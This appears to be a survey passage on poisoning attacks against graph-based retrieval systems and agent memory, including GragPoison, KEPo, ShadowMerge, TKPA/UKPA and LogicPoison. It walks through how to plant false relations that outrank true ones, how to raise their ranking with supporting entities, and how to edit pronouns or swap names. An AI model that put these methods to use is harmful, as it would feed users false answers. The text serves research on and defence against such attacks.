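The copy of the question at the start of a PoisonedRAG passage also does little to help the attack, because Microsoft GraphRAG first compares the question with entity descriptions, not passages. *KEPo* adds that a question contains no complete triple, so the copy contributes little to the graph, while the false claim forms a small community with few links to the rest of the graph. Bare instructions to the model are even less effective, because they name no entities or relations to extract.

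After extraction, a false relation must still rank high enough to be included in a short prompt. In the settings that Liang and colleagues used, the context holds 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with half reserved for original text and a tenth for community summaries. The system first selects the five entities whose descriptions are most similar to the question. It then collects every relation that involves at least one of them and ranks relations between two selected entities above those with only one. Within each group, it puts relations whose endpoints have a higher degree (number of relations) first. It ranks communities by how many of the selected entities they contain.

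Suppose the graph links Dunmere to Orrin Works, the River Ash, a county and a railway station, which gives Dunmere a degree of 4. One false passage has introduced Calder Bay, whose only relation is to Orrin Works. The true and false edges share Orrin Works, so if they fall in the same group, Dunmere's higher degree puts the true edge first. This helps the defender as long as the attacker adds only isolated claims. But the ranking rule counts relations regardless of who wrote them, so an attacker can raise Calder Bay's degree by writing several.

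### GragPoison attacks the links that questions share

Liang and colleagues designed their own attack, GragPoison, to exploit this weakness. It falsifies a relation in the middle of the chain, and it looks for relations shared by several target questions so that one false relation can corrupt several answers.

The attacker first has a language model break each question into steps and infer which entities and relations a correct answer would need. The model may have to leave a gap, such as "Orrin Works is based in some town". Imagine that the attacker wants to spoil four questions:

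- **River:** Which river runs through the town where the maker of the Kestrel pump is based?
- **County:** In which county is the town where Orrin Works is based?
- **Station:** Which railway station serves the town where Orrin Works is based?
- **Founder:** Who founded the company that makes the Kestrel pump?

The table marks the relations that each question depends on.

| Inferred relation | River | County | Station | Founder |
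|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel pump, made by, Orrin Works | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Orrin Works, based in, a town | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The town, on, a river | ✓ | | | |
| The town, in, a county | | ✓ | | |
| The town, served by, a station | | | ✓ | |
| Orrin Works, founded by, a person | | | | ✓ |

The attacker wants the smallest set of relations that touches every question. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. GragPoison uses a greedy rule. If *U* is the set of questions not yet covered and *R*ₓ the relations inferred for question *x*, the next relation to attack is

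$$r_{\text{next}}=\underset{r}{\arg\max}\;\big|\{x\in U:\;r\in R_x\}\big|$$

In the first round, "based in" covers three questions and "made by" covers two, so the attacker picks "based in" and crosses off the river, county and station questions. "Made by" and "founded by" both cover the remaining founder question, so the attacker can pick either. Two false relations are enough for four questions, whereas PoisonedRAG would need separate poison for each. For *n* questions, the greedy rule gives at most about 1 + ln *n* times the smallest possible number of relations.

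To poison the location relation once for the river, county and station questions, the attacker has to realise that "the maker of the Kestrel pump" and "Orrin Works" are the same company. Otherwise the relation in the river question looks different from the one in the other two, and the attacker has to poison it separately.

Next, the attacker adds a competing relation that keeps the first entity and replaces the second with another of the same type, here Calder Bay for Dunmere. The text describing it has to be similar to all the questions that depend on the true relation. GragPoison achieves this by keeping the true relation's wording and changing only the final name. Questions about where Orrin Works is based already resemble a sentence stating where it is based, so they also resemble the false sentence. Stringing the questions together would also make the text similar to them, but the passage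 would grow with every question.

The model would still be given two towns for one company. The attacker tries to settle the conflict by dating the false relation later than the true one, stating that the true one no longer holds, and giving a reason for the change. GragPoison uses this story for a link in the reasoning chain, while CorruptRAG uses much the same story for the final answer.

In the last step, the attacker raises Calder Bay's ranking by inventing supporting relations that link other entities to both Calder Bay and Orrin Works. With five supporting entities, Calder Bay's degree rises from 1 to 6 and overtakes Dunmere's 4. The system is also likely to select the new entities for the question. Since they are close together in the graph, their community contains many selected entities, so its summary ranks higher too. By default, GragPoison generates three versions of each false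 relation and one text for each of the five supporting entities, then scatters them through the collection so that they reach the extracting model in different chunks.

### How often GragPoison succeeds

The table gives results on Microsoft GraphRAG from the comparison with PoisonedRAG, in which GPT-4o wrote the poison. ASRs are untargeted except in the "targeted" column. The "graph known" column comes from the ablation tests, in which Liang and colleagues let the attacker see the relations behind each question. Token counts are per target question for the untargeted attack.

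| Question set | PoisonedRAG ASR | GragPoison ASR | GragPoison ASR, targeted | GragPoison ASR, graph known | PoisonedRAG tokens | GragPoison tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 148.3 | 122.3 |
| Geographic | 59.3% | 76.1% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 154.2 | 104.7 |
| Medical | 58.9% | 75.8% | 73.8% | 83.5% | 164.8 | 133.0 |
| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 98.2% | 138.4 | 116.5 |

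GragPoison beats PoisonedRAG by 17 to 32 points, and on MuSiQue it brings the attack success rate back to the level PoisonedRAG reached against plain RAG. Answers to questions outside the target set did not change, so an operator who watches only overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

The attack saves less text than the 68% that Liang and colleagues claim in their introduction. Their token counts show that it needs 68% to 84% of PoisonedRAG's tokens when GPT-4o writes the poisoned text, a saving of 16% to 32%. When Llama 3.1 8B writes it, the attack needs 42% to 63%, a saving of 37% to 58%. The saving also depends on the target questions sharing relations. With GPT-4o, each false relation reached 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, but an attacker targeting a single question would gain nothing from the set-cover step.

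The smaller Llama model was a weaker attacker than GPT-4o on only some of the question sets. Its ASR was lower on MuSiQue (79.7% against 89.2%) and on the geographic questions (58.7% against 76.1%), because it made more mistakes when inferring the entities and relations. On cyber-security it scored 96.9%, slightly above GPT-4o. An attacker who can see the graph does not have to guess the entities and relations. This requires much more access but adds only 2 to 8 points in the table, with one exception. Llama's ASR on cyber-security questions was lower with the graph (92.0%) than without it.

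In a targeted attack, the supporting entity is the attacker's chosen answer. The poison would connect Calder Bay to the River Lune, so that the model follows the false link to the town and finds the chosen river one step further on. The ASR hardly drops, but the attack needs more tokens, exceeding PoisonedRAG on both MuSiQue (166.4 against 148.3) and the geographic set (174.3 against 154.2). One would expect this increase because several questions can share a false town, but each needs its own false answer.

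PoisonedRAG's four targeted scores are identical to its untargeted ones. True targeted scores would match only if every wrong answer was the one the attacker chose. Liang and colleagues may have reused the untargeted figures. If so, PoisonedRAG's true targeted scores could be lower, and GragPoison's lead would be larger than it appears.

Longer chains offered little protection, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.8% on 130 three-hop MuSiQue questions. A false relation in the middle of a chain can affect many questions that share it but have different final answers. For example, someone who wrongly believes that Orrin Works is in Calder Bay will also get the river, the county and the station wrong.

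### Which parts of the attack matter

Supporting relations had the largest effect in the ablation tests. Liang and colleagues report that going from none to three raised the ASR by 40% to 60%, while going from five to ten added about 1%. This is good evidence for their account of ranking, because the extra relations do little to make the false claim more believable. The evidence for their account of extraction is weaker. They did not measure how much of PoisonedRAG's text the extracting model dropped, although scattering the poison across chunks added 4.2 points on average, which suggests that the model does drop some of the text.

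Of the wording choices, giving the false relation a later date mattered most. Leaving out the date lowered the attack's score by 18.3 points on average and by 32.9 points on the cyber-security set. Liang and colleagues chose dates after the answering model's training had ended, so that the model could not contradict the claim from its own knowledge. Leaving out the reason for the change lowered the score by 11.6 points on average. The largest drop, 23.5 points, was also on the cyber-security set, although the paper's text attributes it to the medical set. Omitting the explicit statement that the old relation no longer holds lowered the score by 7.0 points, and choosing a less similar replacement entity lowered it by 5.2.

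Repeating the same poison text added very little. Writing three different versions of the false relation instead of one helped, but further versions made almost no difference. Once the system has retrieved the false relation, more copies do not make the model much more likely to use it.

The graphs in these tests were small and sparse, which probably favours the attacker. The MuSiQue graph has 1,876 entities and 823 relations, so an average entity has about 0.9 relations. Even the medical graph, the densest, averages about 1.5. A false town with six relations stands out in such a graph. In a large company's graph, where a real town might have hundreds, five supporting entities could leave the false edge well down the list. When Liang and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue graph from a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the documents, the ASR fell only from 92.5% to 89.2% as the collection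 grew, but even the largest of those graphs is tiny by commercial standards.

GragPoison did about as well on two other systems. Its attack success rate on MuSiQue was 89.3% against LightRAG and 92.5% against nano-GraphRAG, an open-source simplification of Microsoft GraphRAG, although a separate replication on LightRAG found lower rates. Liang and colleagues also tested several defences, including perplexity filters, reworded questions, consistency checks and trust scores for sources, and only the trust scores made a large difference.

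### KEPo turns the false fact into the end of a history

GragPoison claims in a single short passage that the world has changed, while KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) expands that claim into a history. The attacker first asks the system the target question and takes the true fact and its approximate date from the reply. A language model then invents an earlier state of affairs that leads up to the true fact, and a series of developments that leads from the true fact to the false one. The finished passage is chronological, with the false fact as the latest stage. In the Kestrel example, it would describe how Orrin Works settled in Dunmere, then why it outgrew the site, and finally its supposed home in Calder Bay.

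Because the passage includes the true fact, its entities match ones already in the graph. The false relation therefore joins the community that the question leads to, instead of being disconnected from the rest of the graph.

*KEPo* also gives a mathematical argument for the history. It rests on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a text *Y* that follows a text *X*,

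$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y\mid X)=p(Y\mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

where |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. Let *f* be the true fact, *f*\* the false one and *L* the invented path between them, and suppose that *L* and *f*\* each have *ℓ* tokens. Anyone who has read *f* and *L* can practically predict *f*\*, so its probability at that point is close to 1. This gives

$$\mathrm{PPL}(L,f^{*}\mid f)\approx p(L\mid f)^{-1/2\ell}<p(f^{*}\mid f)^{-1/2\ell}<p(f^{*}\mid f)^{-1/\ell}=\mathrm{PPL}(f^{*}\mid f)$$

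The passage with a history is thus less surprising than the bare false claim. However, the first inequality assumes that the invented path is more probable than the bare claim, which is plausible but unproven. The second inequality holds for any text, because it divides the same improbability among twice as many tokens. A claim with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ over 20 tokens has a perplexity of 10, and the same probability spread over 40 tokens gives about 3.2. The argument may explain why a model readily accepts the story, but it does not show that the story will rank higher, because none of the ranking rules described above uses perplexity.

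The ablation test is more informative. On questions about a collection of old novels, KEPo had an ASR of 63.3% against LightRAG. The ASR fell to 45.4% without the path leading up to the true fact, 46.5% without the path from the true fact to the false one, and 36.6% without either. Some of that drop could come from length alone, since removing a path shortens the passage. In a separate test on the same novels, the ASR rose quickly with length up to about 100 words and more slowly beyond that.

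An attacker with several targets can also link the poisoned subgraphs. KEPo pairs the passages whose false answers are most similar, finds the highest-degree entity in each passage's subgraph, and invents relations between those entities. This is meant to create one large false community instead of several small ones. Linking helped very little, adding between 0.9 and 1.8 points to the average ASR across the systems tested, and linking too many passages was slightly counterproductive.

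### An outside test of the attacks

*KEPo* compares its attack with three earlier ones on four kinds of system. A language model judged each response, and an attack succeeded only if the response supported the attacker's chosen answer and contained nothing that conflicted with it. The table shows the average targeted ASR in per cent across three question sets: MuSiQue, the novels and the cancer guidelines. Local search starts from entities close to the question, while global search ranks whole communities by their summaries.

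| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GragPoison | KEPo | KEPo, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| nano-GraphRAG, local | 40.1 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| nano-GraphRAG, global | 10.7 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| LightRAG, local | 33.1 | 57.8 | 49.1 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| LightRAG, global | 27.2 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

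All five attacks do equally well against plain RAG, and every graph system lowers their scores. HippoRAG 2 gives the model passages in their original wording, so PoisonedRAG's weaker result there cannot come from a model rewriting the false claim during indexing. Some of the protection must therefore come from how the graph affects retrieval.

Although GragPoison was designed for graphs, on every system in the table its average is below that of CorruptRAG, which Zhang and colleagues designed for plain RAG. The questions partly explain this. GragPoison scored only 28.7% on the cancer guidelines. On MuSiQue, with nano-GraphRAG and local search, it scored 80.2%, compared with the 92.5% that Liang and colleagues reported for the same system. PoisonedRAG also scored lower in this test, at 53.6% compared with 60.2%, so stricter scoring probably accounts for about half of the difference.

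The re-implementation may also have weakened the attack. It used one poison text for each target, whereas GragPoison normally writes three versions of a false relation and five supporting texts. The supporting relations contributed most in the original ablation tests. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of GragPoison with few poison texts, but a less reliable replication of the full attack.

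CorruptRAG's results also undermine the claim, made in both papers, that attacks written for plain RAG fail against graphs. On MuSiQue it scored 83.4% against plain RAG and only slightly less, 79.7%, against nano-GraphRAG with local search. It dropped further against LightRAG (64.5%) and HippoRAG 2 (66.3%). PoisonedRAG lost about 31 points on nano-GraphRAG, even though it planted five texts per question and CorruptRAG planted one. The main difference between the two is that CorruptRAG's text mentions the true answer and describes it as outdated. GragPoison and KEPo do something similar, and the three attacks scored within five points of each other on this test. A passage that explains why the old fact no longer holds seems to survive extraction far better than one that merely contradicts it.

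KEPo's large lead in the averages therefore comes mostly from the novels and the cancer guidelines, whose questions include requests to summarise scattered information. On MuSiQue, it was 3 points ahead of GragPoison on nano-GraphRAG with local search. On LightRAG, it was 1 point behind, or 1 point ahead with linked passages. There is little evidence that the longer history is worth the extra effort for short multi-hop questions like the Kestrel one.

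Global search was much harder to poison on nano-GraphRAG, where no attack scored above 11% on MuSiQue. A few false passages barely change the summary of a large community, so they have little effect on which communities the system picks. This resistance is less useful for questions about specific entities, such as the Kestrel question, because systems use global search mainly for broad questions.

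The poison can work without ranking first. On the cancer guidelines, LightRAG's local search ranked KEPo's text first for only 4.9% of questions but in the top ten for 69.1%, and the attack succeeded on 57.4%. The attack therefore probably succeeded on most of the questions where the poison reached the top ten. The attacker also does not need an expensive model. When Qwen3-14B wrote the poison instead of GPT-4o, the attack success rate on MuSiQue fell by just over 2 points.

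### The same conflict in agent memory

AI agents that keep their memories in a graph are vulnerable to the same kind of false relation. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Mem0, which extracts entities and relations from users' messages and, in a shared deployment, lets one user's message affect another's answers. An attacker with an ordinary account sends a single message, worded so that Mem0 stores a relation with the same entity and relation type as a true one but a different value. The two values compete, as Calder Bay and Dunmere do, because Mem0 keeps both and leaves the model to choose between them. Across medical, shopping and tool-use tasks, the targeted ASR averaged 93.8%, compared with 43.5% for a version of GragPoison adapted to chat messages. A small check on another memory system, Graphiti, gave 80%. In the main tests, each memory held only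 about 20 other messages before the attack, so the false relation competed with far less material than it would in a busy company. In a smaller test with 40 other messages, the ASR was still 90%.

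## Small edits to source documents that damage the graph

An attacker who adds a competing relation, as Liang and colleagues did, has to make it outrank the true one. An attacker who can edit the supplier directory can remove the true relation instead. Changing a word or two may be enough, because the extracting model relies on a few words to match names and pronouns that refer to the same thing.

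### How one word can change a relation

Suppose the supplier directory contains these two sentences:

> Orrin Works buys its castings from Hale Foundry. It has its head office in Dunmere.

Most readers will take "It" to mean Orrin Works. The extracting model will probably do the same and write the triples (Orrin Works, buys from, Hale Foundry) and (Orrin Works, head office in, Dunmere). If an attacker changes "It" to "The foundry", the second triple becomes (Hale Foundry, head office in, Dunmere). The entry still reads naturally and every name in it is correct. But the River Ash, which was two steps from Orrin Works in the clean graph, is now three steps away, through a supplier, so a search with a depth of 2 stops at Dunmere. A deeper search would reach the river but would link it to the wrong company.

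Changing a name can split one node into two. If an edit changes "Orrin Works" to "Orrin Pumps" in the directory, Microsoft GraphRAG creates a second node for the same company because it matches names exactly. The product sheet then links the Kestrel pump to one node and the directory links Dunmere to the other, with no path between them.

The opposite edit merges two companies. Suppose the store also has an entry for Orrin Marine, an unrelated firm in Calder Bay. If the attacker renames that firm "Orrin Works", its address attaches to the pump maker's node and makes the false chain to the River Lune possible. Luo and colleagues list "merge reachability" among the properties that an attack on an agent's memory can optimise.

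A hybrid pipeline can probably recover from a split more easily than from the other errors. HippoRAG 2 links names with similar vectors, so it might reconnect Orrin Pumps to Orrin Works. Vector search might also fetch the directory entry, and the language model could then treat the two names as the same company. Neither mechanism would correct a false merge or a redirected relation.

### Two attacks that edit a few passages or pronouns

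*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that exploit errors of this kind. The targeted knowledge poisoning attack (TKPA) is designed to produce a chosen false answer to a particular question, and the universal one (UKPA) to lower accuracy on every question.

TKPA looks for vulnerable nodes in a graph generated from the text. It then scores the chunks of source text by a weighted sum of three signals, which Wen and colleagues call graph, semantic and attitude. GPT-4o rewrites the highest-scoring chunks and checks whether the answer has changed as intended. Rewriting one chunk gave an attack success rate of 55.8%, two gave 81.3% and three gave 91.2%, and further edits added little. The graph signal was the most useful but reached only 65.3% alone. All three signals with equal weights reached 89.8%, so combining them matters much more than the exact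 weights.

The abstract reports an ASR of 93.1% for TKPA, a figure unchanged in the latest version found, dated 12 August 2025. This is the highest of three results and comes from a text labelled LP. TKPA scored 91.2% on material about the Japanese asset price bubble and 89.5% on the 2007–2008 financial crisis, for an average of 91.3%. On the same texts, PoisonedRAG averaged 70.4%, and a crude edit that inserted emotive words averaged 16.1%. Each text had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes a score by 3 to 5 percentage points and the differences between the texts mean little. TKPA's 21-point lead over PoisonedRAG is harder to attribute to chance.

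The "few words" in the title describes UKPA better than TKPA. TKPA changed 155 words on average in LP and more than 320 in each of the other two texts, although its smallest edits were 48 to 113 words. Five PoisonedRAG passages contain about 150 words of false text, plus five copies of the question. TKPA has the advantage of leaving no new passages to notice, but it doesn't generally need less text.

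An attacker can use UKPA without knowing any questions. GPT-4o finds pronouns and other words that connect one sentence to another and proposes replacements. The attack then extracts entities and relations from each altered version and picks edits that disturb the graph while preserving the sentence's meaning. Wen and colleagues changed 32 of LP's 94,496 words and 60 of the 134,072 words in a text about the Russo-Ukrainian War, less than 0.05% in both cases.

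Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to the links between sentences, reduced accuracy only to 85% on both. Every accuracy in this test is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that it used 20 questions. If so, GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10, which is a real drop, but its true accuracy after the attack could be roughly 30% to 70%.

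Wen and colleagues also measured how much of the graph changed. If *A* is the set of nodes or edges in the clean graph and *B* the corresponding set after the attack, then

$$\text{retention}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}\qquad\qquad \text{Jaccard similarity}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Retention is the share of the original that remains. Jaccard similarity also falls when new nodes or edges appear.

| Measure | Microsoft GraphRAG, war text | Microsoft GraphRAG, LP | LightRAG, war text | LightRAG, LP |
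|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, before and after | 347, 327 | 104, 97 | 436, 405 | 163, 131 |
| Edges, before and after | 379, 390 | 119, 121 | 388, 378 | 175, 167 |
| Node retention | 56% | 58% | 43% | 39% |
| Edge retention | 28% | 35% | 14% | 23% |
| Node Jaccard similarity | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Edge Jaccard similarity | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Node and edge totals changed by about 7% or less, except that LightRAG's graph of LP lost about 20% of its nodes. An operator who only counts nodes and edges could therefore easily miss the damage. In the Microsoft GraphRAG graph of the war text, for example, only 105 of the 379 original edges remain.

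The edits probably didn't cause all of this. They would have had to remove 274 edges with 60 words, more than four edges per word. A language model can also produce different names and relations from the same text on a second run, and the comparison doesn't include a second graph built from the unedited text to measure this variation. The accuracy results are better evidence, because the synonym edits went through the same kind of rebuild and did much less harm.

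The graphs are also very sparse, with LP yielding one node for about every 900 words, so many facts probably depend on a single sentence. If a company repeated its suppliers' addresses in invoices, contracts and delivery notes, those facts would be harder to damage this way. Park and colleagues describe both attacks but compare their own method only with PoisonedRAG and GragPoison, so their tests don't provide an independent check.

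### LogicPoison swaps names across the whole collection

In *LogicPoison*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit documents on a much larger scale. Their attacker can't see the graph, so they use a name-recognition program to list the people, organisations, places, dates and other entities in each document. The attacker estimates how many connections each name's node will have by counting the documents that mention it, then selects the top 5% of names in each type, since these are likely to be the graph's hubs. The attacker then uses a language model to extract the entities needed to answer each target question, and adds those that occur in the documents to the selection.

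The attacker arranges the selected names of each type in a sequence *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ and replaces each one with the name before it:

$$\pi(e_i)=e_{i-1}\quad(i>1),\qquad \pi(e_1)=e_m$$

The replacement applies to every mention in every document. A person's name always becomes another person's name, and a place name becomes another place name, so the sentences remain grammatical. Towns, states and countries all count as places, so a town may become a country. The questions and reference answers do not change.

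Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on plain RAG, Microsoft GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2 and GFM-RAG, which uses a pretrained neural network to search the graph. They used three language models and 500 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. The table shows the untargeted ASR in per cent with GPT-4o-mini. In the text-matching columns, an attack succeeds when the correct answer's text is missing from the response. In the judge columns, it succeeds when a language model decides that the response doesn't match the correct answer.

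| Dataset | System | PoisonedRAG, text matching | LogicPoison, text matching | PoisonedRAG, judge | LogicPoison, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Plain RAG | 61.8 | 92.0 | 72.8 | 91.6 |
| HotpotQA | Microsoft GraphRAG | 66.8 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| HotpotQA | GFM-RAG | 71.6 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 78.0 |
| HotpotQA | HippoRAG 2 | 68.0 | 73.6 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Plain RAG | 64.4 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 91.6 |
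| 2WikiMultihopQA | Microsoft GraphRAG | 58.6 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GFM-RAG | 57.2 | 71.6 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | HippoRAG 2 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| MuSiQue | Plain RAG | 64.0 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 99.2 |
| MuSiQue | Microsoft GraphRAG | 59.6 | 91.4 | 77.6 | 97.0 |
| MuSiQue | GFM-RAG | 70.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 | 93.4 |
| MuSiQue | HippoRAG 2 | 67.2 | 90.2 | 68.0 | 88.0 |

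LogicPoison is ahead in every comparison, including those with the other two language models. Its lead on HippoRAG 2 almost disappears on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA when a model judges the answers.

Xiao and colleagues also tested four other attacks on 2WikiMultihopQA. With Microsoft GraphRAG, GPT-4o-mini and the model judge, LogicPoison had a success rate of 95.6%, compared with 80.4% for prompt injection (planting instructions to the model) and 75.0% for plain disinformation. The 80.4% rate contradicts the paper's claim that a graph structurally prevents prompt injection. Planting copies of the question had a success rate of 15.6%, and GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters, had one of 21.6%. Errors that the system makes without any attack may account for much of these last two rates.

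### Why consistent swapping does not cut the path

Xiao and colleagues explain their results by broken reasoning chains, but the method as published should leave most chains connected. If the clean graph contains the path *a* → *b* → *c*, the rewritten documents produce

$$\pi(a)\rightarrow\pi(b)\rightarrow\pi(c)$$

where π(*x*) = *x* for any name that the attacker didn't select. If the swap affects only the bridge entity *b*, the path becomes *a* → π(*b*) → *c* and still ends at the correct answer. Suppose the attacker replaces "Orrin Works" with "Hale Foundry" throughout the company's documents. The product sheet now names Hale Foundry as the maker of the Kestrel pump, and the directory places Hale Foundry in Dunmere. The system gets the company's name wrong but still finds the River Ash.

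Xiao and colleagues use the example of a question asking where the director of the film *Gaby: A True Story* was born. The director is Luis Mandoki, who was born in Mexico City. They replace Mandoki with Quentin Tarantino and report that the system then answers Knoxville, where Tarantino was born. But replacing every mention of Mandoki would also change the sentence about his birth, so the documents would place Tarantino's birth in Mexico City. The system could still answer Knoxville if the swap missed some mentions, or if the language model relied on what it had learned about Tarantino in training.

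A more likely explanation for the high success rates is that the attack renames the entities in the questions. The published prompt tells the model to use only the question's wording and not to convert descriptions into real names. For the Kestrel question, the model should return "Kestrel pump" and a description such as "the maker of the Kestrel pump". The description isn't a name in the documents, so the next step discards it. Orrin Works will enter the selection only if the question names it or it is among the most common organisations.

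If the swap gives the Kestrel's name to another product, the Heron pump, the employee's question about the Kestrel starts the search at the wrong product. The system then follows the Heron's intact chain to a different maker, town and river. The swap can also remove the correct answer, because the published algorithm doesn't exempt names that are answers.

The results for plain RAG support this explanation. With GPT-4o-mini and text matching, LogicPoison was more successful against plain RAG than against any of the graph systems on all three datasets. Plain RAG has no graph to damage, but it depends on the names in a question matching the names in the right passages.

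Xiao and colleagues also measured how often a system retrieved every entity in the true chain. The rate fell from 80.3% to 4.9% for GFM-RAG and from 87.1% to 2.6% for HippoRAG 2. If the researchers matched entities by their original names, they would have counted an intact chain as missing when its entities had been renamed.

Some chains probably do break, because documents often shorten names after the first mention. A program that replaces "Luis Mandoki" may leave "Mandoki" unchanged later in the same article. The extracting model would then receive two names for one person, the kind of split described above.

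### What each attacker must know and be able to edit

None of these attackers needs access to the stored graph, but they all need the source text and permission to change it.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker edits | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TKPA | The text, a graph generated from it and the target question | About three chunks | A chosen false answer |
| UKPA | The text | 32 to 60 words in the tests | Lower accuracy on all questions |
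| LogicPoison, common names | The text | Every mention of the top 5% of names in each type | Wrong answers in general |
| LogicPoison, names from questions | The text and the target questions | Every mention of those names | Wrong answers to those questions |

An employee with edit rights to a few important documents could carry out TKPA or UKPA, but LogicPoison requires edit rights to almost the entire collection. HotpotQA's collection contains 71,508 distinct entities, and the attacker replaces the top 5%, about 3,600 names, wherever they occur. The most plausible LogicPoison attacker is therefore someone upstream, such as a supplier of a ready-made document collection. Xiao and colleagues report that LogicPoison injects no tokens, compared with about 297,000 for PoisonedRAG, but that count excludes changes to existing text.

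An attacker who swaps only common names wouldn't need to know what users will ask. On 2WikiMultihopQA with Microsoft GraphRAG and GPT-4o-mini, this attack had a success rate of 75.0%, measured by text matching. Swapping only the names from the questions gave an attack success rate of 70.0%, and swapping both gave 78.4%.

Only TKPA is designed to make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. To do the same in the Kestrel example, an attacker would have to edit the text to place Orrin Works in a town whose river is the Lune. Breaking the link to Dunmere is easier but gives the attacker no control over the model's response. The model may decline to answer, guess or fall back on its training. Tang and colleagues create the same kind of gap by deleting connecting triples from the graph assembled for one question.

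LogicPoison's untargeted rates include refusals and questions that the clean system already got wrong. By the stricter rule of Park and colleagues, UKPA's drop in accuracy from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG would be a success rate of about 47% among the questions originally answered correctly, assuming no wrong answer became right. TKPA's 93.1% is harder to achieve than LogicPoison's rates or UKPA's drop, because the system has to give the answer that the attacker intended.

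Paraphrasing the questions offered almost no protection against edited documents in Xiao and colleagues' tests, lowering LogicPoison's attack success rate by at most 1 percentage point. Checking the evidence is also unreliable. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites a checking agent that reliably blocked injected instructions but had difficulty with swapped names in otherwise genuine text. It also reports that LightRAG's entity and relation descriptions don't include their source document, which makes it hard to trace a false relation back to the edited sentence.

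## Direct changes to stored triples

An attacker who can write to the graph can store a false triple directly, such as (Orrin Works, based in, Calder Bay), without having to get it past an extraction model. In KG-RAG, where new documents never change the graph, this is the main way to plant a false fact. Some widely used graphs, including Wikidata, accept edits from the public, so an attacker does not always need to break in.

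Researchers were attacking knowledge graphs by 2019, before RAG existed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *RAG Safety* that most of this work targeted embedding models, which learn a vector for each entity and relation and use the vectors to predict missing triples. The attacker chose false triples that would push the vectors towards a wrong prediction. In RAG, a language model reads the triples themselves, so a false triple works only if the system retrieves it for the question and the model treats it as true. A triple that moves a vector a long way may meet neither condition. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Oracle Poisoning* that defences that make embeddings more robust also cannot protect an agent that reads query results straight from the database.

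### Completing a path to a wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can inspect the graph and add triples to it but cannot see the retriever, the language model or the prompts. The attacker knows the target question but not its correct answer. Each new triple may use only entities and relations already in the graph, because an unfamiliar name would be easier to notice. Zhao and colleagues rule out deletions because many real graphs require extra permissions for them.

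The attacker first has GPT-4 propose five plausible wrong answers, then matches them to entities in the graph. For the Kestrel question, these would be five other rivers, including the Lune. A second language model, trained on the graph, then predicts relation paths, which are sequences of relations that would lead to an answer. A likely path for this question is "made by", "based in", "on the river".

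For a relation path of *l* steps, the attacker follows the first *l* − 1 through true triples, starting from the question's entity *e*_q, and adds a false triple for the last step, ending at the wrong answer *â*:

$$e_q\xrightarrow{r_1}e_1\xrightarrow{r_2}\cdots\xrightarrow{r_{l-1}}e_{l-1}\xrightarrow[\text{false}]{r_l}\hat a$$

In the example, the true steps lead from the Kestrel pump to Orrin Works and then to Dunmere. The attacker adds (Dunmere, on the river, River Lune) there. The resulting chain doesn't need Calder Bay and shares every step with the true chain except the last, so a search that follows these relations to the River Ash will also reach the River Lune. If the graph has too few suitable endpoints, the attacker picks a random entity as a bridge and adds false triples for the whole path.

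### Results on Freebase questions

Zhao and colleagues attacked all the test questions in two sets built on Freebase. WebQSP has 1,628 test questions, of which about a third need two hops and none need more. Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) has 3,531, of which 39% need two hops and 21% need three or more. Each question came with its own extract of Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples. The attack was limited to four poisoned triples for each wrong answer and 20 per question, or roughly 0.5% of the extract.

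They tested four KG-RAG systems that find their evidence in different ways:

- **RoG** uses a language model fine-tuned on the graph to predict relation paths. It follows those paths from the question's entity, and the same model writes the answer.
- **GCR** collects every path up to a set length from the question's entity. A graph-trained model selects several paths with candidate answers, and a general-purpose model gives the final answer.
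- **G-retriever** finds entities and relations whose vectors resemble the question, joins them into a subgraph, and has a neural network turn the subgraph into vectors that the language model takes as input.
- **SubgraphRAG** scores each triple separately, by its meaning and its distance from the question's entities, and gives the best ones to the language model as text.

The table shows scores in per cent before and after the attack. These questions often have several correct answers, so F1 balances the share of the system's answers that are correct against the share of correct answers that it found. Exact match requires the system's answers to be identical to the full set of correct answers. The last column comes closest to a targeted ASR, but it counts any of the attacker's five wrong answers as a success.

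| System | Questions | F1 | Exact match | At least one correct answer | False answer listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 70.3 → 38.1 | 45.8 → 8.9 | 85.9 → 75.6 | 42.8 |
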